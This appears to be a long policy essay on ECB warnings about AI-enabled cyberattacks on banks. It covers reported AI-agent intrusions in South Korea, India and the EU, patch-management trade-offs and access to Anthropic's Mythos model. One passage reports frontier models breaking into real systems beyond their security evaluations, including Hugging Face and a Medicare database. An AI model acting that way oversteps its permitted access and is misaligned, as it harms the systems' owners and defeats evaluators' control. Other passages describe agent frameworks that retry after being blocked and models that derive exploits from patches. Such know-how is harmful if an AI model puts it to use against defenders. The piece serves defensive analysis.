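Criminals were already using AI against banks when Elderson spoke, but mainly for fraud. In a speech in Zurich on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), he described criminals who had used AI-generated identities to create thousands of fake customers, taken out loans in their names and cost a bank millions. Such fraud requires convincing documents and faces but doesn't require the ability to break into computers.

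In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, made a forecast similar to Elderson's, warning that AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. Between then and late September, software makers issued patches at record rates, but nobody observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

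During security evaluations over the summer, advanced models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests. Most used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australian officials said that they had also hacked the country's Medicare database. Because the developers were running their own models, these cases are not evidence that criminals had the same tools.

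That evidence began to appear on 30 September, with the first reports of break-ins at South Korean banks. A week later, at least seven institutions were known to be affected, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called the break-ins the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The stolen data included customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing history. By 14 October, South Korea's financial regulator had raised the total to 16 firms, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*.

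The attackers appear to have used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed program for testing a network's defences by attacking it. ARTEX belongs to a class of programs that the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which use AI models to work on the steps of a break-in but are not language models themselves. According to India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, attackers use such frameworks to run several AI agents in parallel, which look for exposed systems and possible ways in. When a request fails or a defence blocks it, the agents change their method and try again. Once inside, they use valid passwords and ordinary administrative functions to go deeper.

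*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had identified the models involved in the Korean attacks as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, which are Chinese, and Grok 4.6, which is American. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker looking for money, but the police had not established whether one person or a group was responsible.

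*AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) described the attackers as entering through peripheral sites, so the banks' main systems may not have been the entry point. It attributed the apparent failures to lapses in basic cyber hygiene. The regulator reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130, nearly a quarter.

Two more cases came to light in November. In the Indian case, the attackers triggered unauthorised payments. The victim in the other case was an EU institution.

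| | South Korea | European Commission | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to light | 30 September | 19 November (first signs on 22 October) | November |
| Victims | 16 financial firms | Personnel systems | Banks, other financial firms and payment providers |
| Reported harm | About 100,000 personal records exposed | Payroll, leave requests and other services disrupted for more than ten days | Unauthorised payments worth tens of millions of rupees |
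| Reported tools | ARTEX | ARTEX | ARTEX, PentAGI and others |

The Commission's spokesperson called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, citing CERT-EU, the service Elderson had told banks to learn from. The Commission caused some of the disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution, according to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. The EU had not previously reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to an Associated Press story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

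The Indian attacks come closest to what a bank supervisor fears. According to CERT-In, as reported in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers changed business records or approval arrangements and then let the legitimate payment process run. The payments raised no alert because they went through trusted systems as usual. A patch would not have stopped that step, although another Indian agency said the intruders first got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers. In one campaign, AI tools cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours.

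CERT-In also found attackers using AI to write exploits for known flaws, partly by analysing patches. This is the third ability Elderson attributed to Mythos. CERT-In found it used against organisations across business, government and research, but did not link it specifically to the bank thefts or report how quickly the exploits worked.

By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But it had not seen attackers exploit any new kind of weakness, and thought the AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. The agents did make attacks faster and more persistent. They search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and are cheap to run in large numbers. They are also noisy, so a bank that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing them,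 at least until somebody builds a stealthier framework.

So Elderson was right that banks had little time, but partly for a reason he didn't give. He worried about criminals getting abilities like those of Mythos, but four and a half months later they were stealing data from banks with models that almost anyone could use. None of these accounts describes criminals chaining minor flaws as skillfully as Mythos had, so that danger was still to come.

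### The PHP flaws of October

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, publicly tested the fear of rapid exploitation. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, after researchers reported the flaws following audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. As a precaution, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

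By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a long time if an exploit takes hours, so the case counts against the bleakest predictions. But it is weak evidence that attackers were slow, because defenders reacted unusually quickly. The BBC, for example, restricted its own website, which it would not have done for a less famous flaw.

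### Elderson's "price of admission"

If criminals could do so much with ordinary models, the cost of an attack may matter more to banks than the power of the best model. Elderson had made a similar argument in his June speech. He said cyberattacks had disrupted payments, delayed services and in a few cases caused notable losses, but none had threatened the survival of a major bank. He attributed this to years of investment and supervision, which had made banks expensive to attack. Many criminals could not pay that "price of admission" and attacked less prepared sectors instead.

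Elderson argued that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper. A sophisticated attack used to take deep expertise and often weeks or months of trial and error. If a model does that work, the cost of finding and exploiting each additional flaw falls, "possibly by orders of magnitude". More people can then afford to attack, and existing attackers can attack more often.

Cheaper attacks could matter even if AI never made an individual attack more likely to succeed. Suppose breaking into a bank is worth €100,000 to a criminal and one attempt in a hundred works. An attempt is worth making only if it costs less than €1,000. Weeks of a specialist's time cost far more, so the criminal looks for an easier victim. If AI cut the cost to a few hundred euros an attempt, the same bank with the same defences would be worth attacking.

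A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, well below that threshold, but this covers only the computing. A criminal also has to gain initial access, avoid detection and get the money out, and AI may not make all of those cheaper. Elderson gave no figures for the fall in costs, so "orders of magnitude" was a conjecture.

He also said current evidence suggested the new models might defeat defences once considered state of the art. This claim went somewhat further than AISI's published network tests in June, which covered only weakly defended targets. Zero Energy has since given it better support.

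AI also makes defence cheaper. A bank can use a model to find its own flaws, and Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. Wendelborn and colleagues were less hopeful, at least about the near term. They argued that attackers can use cheap agents, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they use them, and make decisions more slowly because of regulation. Cheap models suit large volumes of simple work, such as trying thousands of possible ways into a network, only one of which has to succeed.

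Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, reached a similar conclusion in September on technical grounds. Attackers can let an AI agent act on its own and accept its mistakes. Autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough for organisations to rely on, and a bank cannot accept a mistake that stops its payments.

But the NCSC also thought that established security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which limits the argument. Cheaper attacks are a serious problem mainly for banks that have left a forgotten password or an exposed server somewhere. Elderson admitted in June that some banks were still poorly prepared, and cheaper attacks probably matter most for them.

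In the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), chief executive Richard Horne warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### What the incident figures can show

If attacks on banks are becoming cheaper, they should eventually become more common, but the ECB's data cannot yet show whether that is happening in the euro area. The number of cyber incidents that banks reported to the ECB rose sharply until the end of 2024, but Elderson warned in a footnote to his speech that the 2025 figures are not comparable. DORA had changed the reporting thresholds, so the ECB received fewer reports.

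The special feature used a different source, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which also has gaps. The repository records publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure, and leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. Its criteria were widened in February 2023, which may explain part of the rise since then. Recent attacks can also take time to appear.

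Another ECB finding seems to weigh against Elderson's concern. Malicious actions made up a relatively small share of major incidents at euro area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). A bank that spent its whole budget defending against AI-aided hackers would neglect the more common non-malicious incidents, such as failed updates and faulty hardware.

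However, the small share may partly reflect the reporting rules. Under DORA the ECB also receives reports of operational failures unrelated to attacks, which lower the malicious share in any count that includes them. Past frequency is also a poor guide to a risk that began to change only in the autumn of 2026. Unlike a faulty update, an attacker with a cheap AI agent can keep looking for other weak points after the bank fixes the first one.

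## Why he wanted minor flaws fixed at once

Elderson's request to fix minor flaws right away would change a bank's daily work more than anything else he asked for in May. Banks normally repair serious flaws first and leave minor ones for scheduled maintenance, weeks or months later. That order made sense while attackers needed a long time to combine minor flaws or to learn from patches. If AI makes both quick, waiting becomes more dangerous. But hurrying is also risky, because a poorly tested patch can disable a system as completely as an attack can.

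### How a bank patches its systems

A bank can't patch software it doesn't know it has, so it first needs an inventory of its own programs, the products it buys, the open-source components inside both, and the machines they run on. HSBC alone runs more than 9,000 applications, according to the technology news site The Stack. If one of them contains an open-source library that nobody has recorded, the security team won't realise that a newly announced flaw in the library affects the bank.

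When somebody reports a flaw, the software's maker or a public database usually gives it a severity score. The most common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it over a network, needs no account to do so and could cause a lot of damage. Flaws that score 9 or more are rated critical, and those below 4 are rated low.

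The bank then sets its own priority, because the basic score doesn't reflect where the software runs. A medium flaw on the server where customers log in may need fixing before a critical one on a test machine with no network connection. Banks commonly set a deadline for each level, such as a few days for critical flaws and a few months for low ones.

Staff then test the patch by installing it on a copy of the system and checking that everything still works, including the links to other systems. For example, a patch that changes how a program handles dates might be harmless on a laptop but stop a payment system from sending instructions to the system that settles them.

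After a patch passes its tests, the bank waits to install it until a change window, a period when interrupting the service does the least harm. HSBC Singapore warns customers that its app and online banking may be unavailable from midnight to 6 a.m. every weekend. In Australia, HSBC planned five hours of changes early one Sunday in February and expected to send no payments during them, according to *External NPP Participant Scheduled Maintenance* (2026), a customer notice from the payment company Azupay. Patches have to share these few hours with new features and other upgrades.

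Finally, the bank installs the patch on a few machines, watches for problems and then installs it on the rest, with a plan for undoing the change if necessary. Banks usually patch critical flaws faster, with shorter tests and without waiting for the weekend. Elderson was in effect asking them to handle many more flaws this way.

### What chaining changes

Security teams put off fixing minor flaws because each step of a fix takes staff time, any change might break something, and an attacker gains little from a minor flaw alone. But this reasoning relies on severity scores, which rate each flaw separately and so miss chains of flaws like the one Cloudflare saw Mythos build.

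The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of flaws. A hypothetical bank with 40 minor flaws would have 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible sets of three. If a human expert needed an hour to judge each set of three, judging them all would take more than five years of full-time work. A hundred copies of an AI model working at the same pace would finish in just over four days. Most combinations would lead nowhere because the flaws sit in unrelated systems, but an attacker needs only one that works.

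The number of combinations also falls quickly once a bank starts fixing the flaws. If it fixes ten of the 40, the number of pairs falls by 44%, to 435, and the number of sets of three by 59%, to 4,060. This is probably the best argument for Elderson's request, because each minor repair removes every combination that included the flaw and is therefore more useful than one would judge from the flaw's score alone.

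However, the bank may not need to fix all 40 at once. Suppose only four of the flaws are in systems that face the internet, and an outside attacker has to start with one of them. Fixing those four breaks every chain that begins outside the bank. The other 36 would still be useful to a dishonest employee or a criminal with a stolen password, so the bank would still have to fix them, but it could do so in a sensible order. To choose that order, it has to know how its systems connect. A bank with a poor inventory can't tell which flaws an attacker is likely to start with, so it has more reason to fix everything it finds at once.

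### The 30-minute claim

The ability to work back from a patch matters at a later stage, between the patch's release and its installation. Eleven days after the newsletter interview, Elderson gave a figure for how little time banks had.

Elderson spoke to the *Financial Times* shortly before a meeting on 26 May at which the ECB planned to warn banks about the latest AI models. Bloomberg Law's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the cybersecurity issues banks and the ECB had been working on for years were all still valid but "need to be dealt with faster". According to the website AskFuzz, he told banks in musical terms to go from "andante" to "presto".

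AskFuzz also reported that Elderson said attackers can now reverse-engineer a fix within 30 minutes. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* gives the same figure and says this used to take several weeks. ActuIA credits The Next Web with relaying the interview, but The Next Web wrote only that AI models could do this "within minutes". None of these accounts explains where Elderson got the 30-minute figure.

Anthropic's published work from before the interview contains no obvious source for what he said. The exploits that Carlini and colleagues described in detail in April took half a day or more. The closest match is the 31 minutes Mythos needed to produce its first crash from a Windows patch, but Xiao and colleagues didn't publish that until June. Somebody may have told the ECB about similar results earlier.

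The figure is plausible if he meant only finding the flaw behind a patch, since a crash is good evidence that the model has found the right place. Writing an exploit takes longer, and the fastest in the June tests took just under an hour.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, was less careful about this difference. In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), it wrote that AI models could now craft exploits "in a matter of minutes or hours", without citing a test. The June results clearly support "hours" but only just support "minutes".

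For most banks, the exact time an attacker needs matters less than it seems to. If a patch comes out on a Tuesday and the bank waits until the weekend to install it, the system stays vulnerable for about four days, even if testing adds no delay. An attacker will be ready long before then, whether they need half an hour or twelve hours.

If 30 minutes is right, though, a bank cannot rely on faster patching alone, because no bank can test a patch and install it everywhere in that time. Until the patch is installed, it would have to protect the system another way, for instance by blocking outside access to the affected service, much as the BBC limited access to its site during the PHP scare in October. Quick patching would still help, because more attackers are likely to get an exploit as the days pass.

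Patches also make chaining easier, because they reveal minor flaws as well as serious ones. A bank that waits until the next quarter to patch a minor flaw gives attackers up to three months to find a second flaw to combine with it.

### When patches arrive faster than banks can test them

The ESRB described the main objection to patching everything at once, although it was writing about critical flaws. It said financial institutions mostly patch reactively, through periodic updates and ad hoc responses to newly disclosed flaws. This worked because serious flaws were rarely discovered. Researchers often gave the software's maker 90 days to prepare a patch before publishing the details, and a bank could deal with each case separately.

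The ESRB warned that if AI finds too many critical flaws in a short time, institutions may have to choose between testing every patch properly, which leaves them exposed while the backlog grows, and testing less, which risks causing outages. Elderson's request makes this choice harder because institutions would also have to patch minor flaws urgently.

Another hypothetical bank receives 300 patches a week and can test 200, so its backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 1,200 after 12 weeks. If the bank tests patches in the order they arrive, a new one then waits six weeks. If it tests the most serious first, those go through promptly and the backlog fills with patches for minor flaws, the kind Elderson was worried about.

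The bank can stop the backlog growing by testing each patch less thoroughly, which raises its capacity to 300 a week. If this also raises the share of faulty patches that slip through from 1% to 3%, the bank will go from making two bad changes a week (1% of 200) to nine (3% of 300). Alternatively, it could keep its old standard and pay for more testers and better tools.

| Invented bank's choice | Patches installed per week | Faulty share | Bad changes per week | Backlog after 12 weeks |
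|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep testing fully | 200 | 1% | 2 | 1,200 |
| Test less | 300 | 3% | 9 | 0 |
| Expand testing | 300 | 1% | 3 | 0 |

Over the 12 weeks, testing less causes 84 more bad changes than keeping the full tests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those changes do. Staff can undo most faulty patches within hours, but they can't take back stolen customer data. However, a fault in the main payment system stops every customer's payments at once, while most unpatched flaws never lead to a break-in. A bank might reasonably test less on office laptops and keep full tests for payments.

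Expanding the testing team is the best of the three choices, but it takes money and time. AI might make it cheaper. *A Mythos moment?*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, calls swift use of frontier models to review code and fix flaws "essential". Banco de España was more cautious. It thought quicker reactions required banks to decide faster and created new uncertainty about the technical quality of the fixes. A model that writes 300 patches a week doesn't help much if people have to check each one by hand.

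The Bank of England raised the same two dangers in its July report on financial stability. According to a summary by the banking trade body UK Finance (2026), the Bank signalled that frontier AI could leave less time to manage vulnerabilities and increase the risk of operational disruption.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2026

The surge in flaws that the ESRB feared had arrived by the autumn. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck, cited in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

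Microsoft's monthly updates grew just as sharply. In September it fixed roughly 972 flaws, a record at the time, and 112 of them were critical (Schneier, 2026). In October it fixed over 1,400, more than in any full year before 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

These totals overstate the work for a bank, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update and the bank tests the update as a whole instead of running 1,400 separate tests. Bundling also fixes minor flaws at the same time as critical ones, so following Elderson's advice adds little work for software like Windows. But a larger update changes more code at once, so more can go wrong and the cause of a failure is harder to find.

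Many other flaws have no patch to install yet. Within a week of Mythos's announcement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* that an industry veteran thought the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. Anthropic's own figures somewhat supported this view. Six weeks into Project Glasswing, the company said that researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, according to Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*.

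By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a critical review by VulnCheck that Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have made some repairs that the ledger had not yet picked up, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who cannot suddenly deal with hundreds of reports.

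A bank cannot follow the instruction to fix a flaw right away if no patch exists, but it can switch off the affected feature, restrict access to it or move the system to a separate part of the network. If the maintainers catch up, thousands of patches may arrive within a few months, which would make the testing queue much longer.

### Ranking flaws by likely exploitation

VulnCheck's figures also contain the best argument against treating every flaw as urgent. In 2026, attackers were known to have exploited only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or about 1,400 of the first 100,000. That share held steady while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too, and banks did face more danger than a year earlier.

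In the invented bank's backlog of 1,200 patches, 1.4% is about 17, counting one flaw per patch. If the bank knew which 17, it could install them all using less than a tenth of one week's testing capacity. It can't know exactly, but even if it had to fix ten flaws for every one that attackers would use, it could fully test those 170 patches within a week.

Tools for making such guesses already exist. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by an international association of security teams, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A bank can combine this information with what it knows about which of its systems face the internet and which carry out critical services.

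Elderson's argument points to a weakness in this method, which bases its predictions on past attacks. Few past attackers had the patience to chain minor flaws. If AI makes chaining easy, attackers may turn next to the flaws that look safest from that record. A catalogue of exploited flaws is also of little help to the first victims, and its warning comes later relative to the attack when an exploit takes only hours to write.

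Mass discovery also weakens the older scoring system. The notes to GRC's *Security Now! #1080*, a long-running podcast, point out that the public system for numbering flaws assumes that human researchers find them one at a time. A model might report 300 in a single pass, many of them in the same component. The notes suggest that it may then no longer make sense to treat each flaw separately. This could be good news for a bank, because replacing one badly written component would remove all the flaws in it.

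So far, the evidence favours ranking flaws. The share of flaws being exploited had not risen by mid-November, seven months after the announcement of Mythos, and Britain's NCSC had not seen attackers use any new kind of weakness. This evidence can't rule out undetected attacks, and it is a weak guide to 2027. A sensible bank would probably keep ranking its flaws but move minor ones up the list if they could give an attacker a first foothold or a way from one important system to the next.

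### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was to blame. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

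AI may still have contributed indirectly, since organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. It is one confirmed example of the outages the ESRB had warned about, and the NSA has far more technical staff than most banks.

It would be a mistake to assume that the other outages had the same explanation, because large systems also fail for ordinary reasons and several failures in one week can be a coincidence. That includes the outage at JPMorgan Chase, where the explanation is most tempting because it was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners and had more AI-found flaws to fix than most.

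### The ECB's more careful wording in July

The ECB returned to the subject of patching on 7 July, when Claudia Buch, chair of the Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of significant institutions to ask for action plans. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), includes "accelerate vulnerability and patch management at scale" among its short-term priorities. It does not mention minor flaws or repeat the phrase "right away".

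Buch instead asked banks to work in order, starting by identifying their IT assets, including open-source components and software from other companies. They should then prioritise technology at the perimeter, where their systems meet the internet. Cloud systems and the bank's own data centres can follow, with a focus on critical internal systems and the tools that protect other systems. With a similar approach, the hypothetical bank with 40 minor flaws could stop outside attackers by fixing the four that faced the internet. Buch added that threats can also start inside a bank, so banks can't secure only the perimeter.

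Her advice on speed tries to avoid both of the ESRB's bad options. She said banks should be able to carry out "rapid, risk-based remediation while maintaining operational stability", and should prepare and staff for more frequent patching in larger volumes. In the invented example, she was asking for the third row of the table. She also told boards and senior managers to check whether their budgets, staff and capacity for making changes were sufficient. This makes them partly responsible for the problem, and they can pay for a solution, whereas a head of security told to patch faster may only be able to cut the tests.

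Old systems need different treatment because their makers may no longer patch them. Buch advised banks to replace or update such systems, or to add controls around those they can't replace. She also advised banks to assume that attackers will get through the outer defences, possibly using a zero-day. Dividing the network into segments and checking every user and device then makes it harder for attackers to combine one flaw with others.

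The July letter fits the milder reading of Elderson's words in May, that banks should reconsider flaws they had wrongly dismissed. Taken literally, "must be fixed right away" in the ECB interview would have meant fast-tracking every minor flaw, which the letter does not require. The letter is the better guide for a bank deciding what to do first, but it leaves out why old decisions about minor flaws need another look, which Elderson's interview helps explain.

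Neither of them set a time limit for patches. In May, The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* interpreted the ECB's position to mean that monthly cycles were no longer adequate and that banks would have to patch critical systems within days or hours. Patching that quickly is a reasonable target for an internet-facing server, but for a payment system with dozens of connections it could force the cuts in testing that the ESRB warned about.

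### What banks did

American banks with access to Mythos faced the problem first. Some of their emergency fixes might interrupt services for customers, according to ActuIA's account of Reuters reporting. The banks had evidently decided that a planned interruption was better than leaving a known flaw unfixed.

HSBC took a broader step in December. Its chief information officer, Stuart Riley, told staff in a memo seen by Sky News that the bank was "redirecting all technology effort for the remainder of the year" to cyber-resilience (Quinn, 2026, *HSBC Puts Entire Tech Workforce on Cyber Defence Duty*). With its operating committee's agreement, HSBC suspended all technology changes that were not mandatory. Riley said no specific event had triggered the decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push*).

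Such a pause helps with patching because it frees testers and hours in the change windows that new features would otherwise take up. It also makes faults easier to trace, because fewer other recent changes could have caused a failure that follows a patch. In the invented example, the pause would move a bank towards the third row of the table without a long search for new staff.

Regulators have used the same measure to prevent outages. In 2023 Singapore's financial regulator imposed a six-month pause on non-essential IT changes at DBS, the country's largest bank, so that the bank would focus on making its digital banking reliable again, according to Glenbrook's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Imposes Six-Month Pause on DBS Bank’s Non-Essential Activities*.

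HSBC's decision is only weak evidence that Elderson's advice had changed how banks patch. HSBC is based in London, so the ECB doesn't supervise the group as a whole, and the memo came amid new worries that AI could undermine encryption as well as find software flaws. Pausing is also easier in December, since many banks limit changes around the end of the year anyway. A bank can't put off improving its products indefinitely, and people will still be finding flaws in January.

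Another HSBC project could do more in the long run. The bank plans to retire 3,000 of its applications within two years and had already closed more than 1,100 when The Stack reported on the plan. Its stated aim was to free up money for AI, but closing an application also removes all its flaws, including minor ones.

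## Preparing without access to Mythos

When Elderson spoke in May 2026, several large American banks were using Mythos to look for flaws in their systems, while euro-area banks had to rely on other tools. Euro-area banks could do most of what he asked without Mythos, but they could not find out which flaws an attacker with a similar model would discover. Europe's position improved slowly. The EU's cybersecurity agency received a later version of the model in September, and in October Anthropic invited security teams to apply for access.

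### Who had Mythos in May

Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 members, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's announcement named only the eleven launch partners. They included Apple, Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

JPMorganChase was the only bank on the public list. In April, Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain reported for Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Bank of America had also been a member from the start. Other American banks had since said they had access too.

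On 12 May, the day before Elderson's interview came out, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) described how a few of the largest American banks were using the model. According to Quartz's (2026) summary, Mythos was finding between several hundred and several thousand weaknesses, most of them of low to moderate severity. The banks were fixing within days weaknesses they might previously have left for weeks, and were sharing findings with community and regional banks that had no access to Mythos. The American banks were therefore already treating minor flaws much as Elderson would ask euro-area banks to treat them.

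Also on 12 May, officials from MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who was visiting Japan. The American side signalled it would "positively consider" giving the banks access to Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model* reported that they expected to get access by the end of May, but first had to pass security vetting and sign agreements with Anthropic.

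Elderson said that only organisations in the United States had Mythos. That was not quite right, because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model by mid-April. Starling Insights quotes a British government letter of 15 April that cites the results. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB convenes European banks to tackle cyber threat by Claude Mythos*, an article about Elderson's later *Financial Times* interview, also leaves out the British institute by describing the recipients as non-European and "mainly US".

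His statement is more accurate for banks. In April, senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters that they knew of no European financial institution with access. Britain may have been a partial exception. According to Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the British government on AI in finance, said in July that a very small number of banks there had the model, mainly the British operations of American lenders. She did not say when they had received it. Elderson's advice still applies, since the banks he was addressing did not have the model.

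### European access from April to December

Reports in April suggested that European banks would soon get access to Mythos. Bloomberg reported on 16 April that Anthropic was ready to offer the model to British banks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks*. Later that month, Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Anthropic also planned to include banks elsewhere in Europe.

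Europeans disagreed about how widely Anthropic should share the model. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted "all relevant institutions" to have such technology so that it would not distort competition. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but that Anthropic was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. His support for the limits is more persuasive because his bank stood to gain from wider access.

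In May the European Commission confirmed that it had met Anthropic and received a technical briefing. Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* reported that the Commission wanted European banks and companies to be able to test their defences with the model. Anthropic also agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). The authorities could learn about the risks from these briefings, but banks could not use them to search their own code.

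Some banks looked for substitutes. Payment Expert reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was offering European banks its GPT-5.5 model. BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, was among several institutions helping the French company Mistral develop its own cybersecurity model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

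Anthropic made its first concrete offer to the EU after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. It invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use Mythos, but the EU first had to set up secure access, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, once each had met Anthropic's security requirements. Two days later Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, confirmed that it was getting access, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026).

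On 9 June, Anthropic launched two more models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, it switched both off for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some early users, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to the original Mythos, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The article's summary describes ENISA as cut off, but ENISA had only been offered access.

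In May, ActuIA attributed the gap in access to Mythos between American and European banks to a commercial decision by Anthropic. From 12 June, the order meant that Anthropic's consent alone was no longer enough for Europe to get access.

By the end of June, Anthropic had permission to release Mythos 5 to trusted American organisations. Crosman (2026) reports in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the start of July with extra safeguards, which pass requests that trigger its security controls to the older Opus 4.8. This seriously limits a bank that wants to test its own systems by attacking them, because Opus 4.8 was far worse than Mythos at writing exploits in Anthropic's June experiments with patches.

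Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that euro-area banks still lacked access to Mythos on 7 July, when the ECB gave them until 31 October to submit action plans. A week later, Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun to roll out Mythos 5 outside the United States, but large British banks still had no date for access.

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September and began testing it, an EU spokesman said in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The negotiations with Anthropic had taken five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA could now see for itself what the model did and warn others, but it could look for flaws in banks' code only if the banks handed it over.

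Banks got a possible way to seek access themselves on 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program. The program lets security professionals apply for Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. It has three levels of access, and existing members of Project Glasswing move to one called Specialized Access. The notice does not name any banks. Even a euro-area bank that applied on the first day had less than four weeks before its action plan was due.

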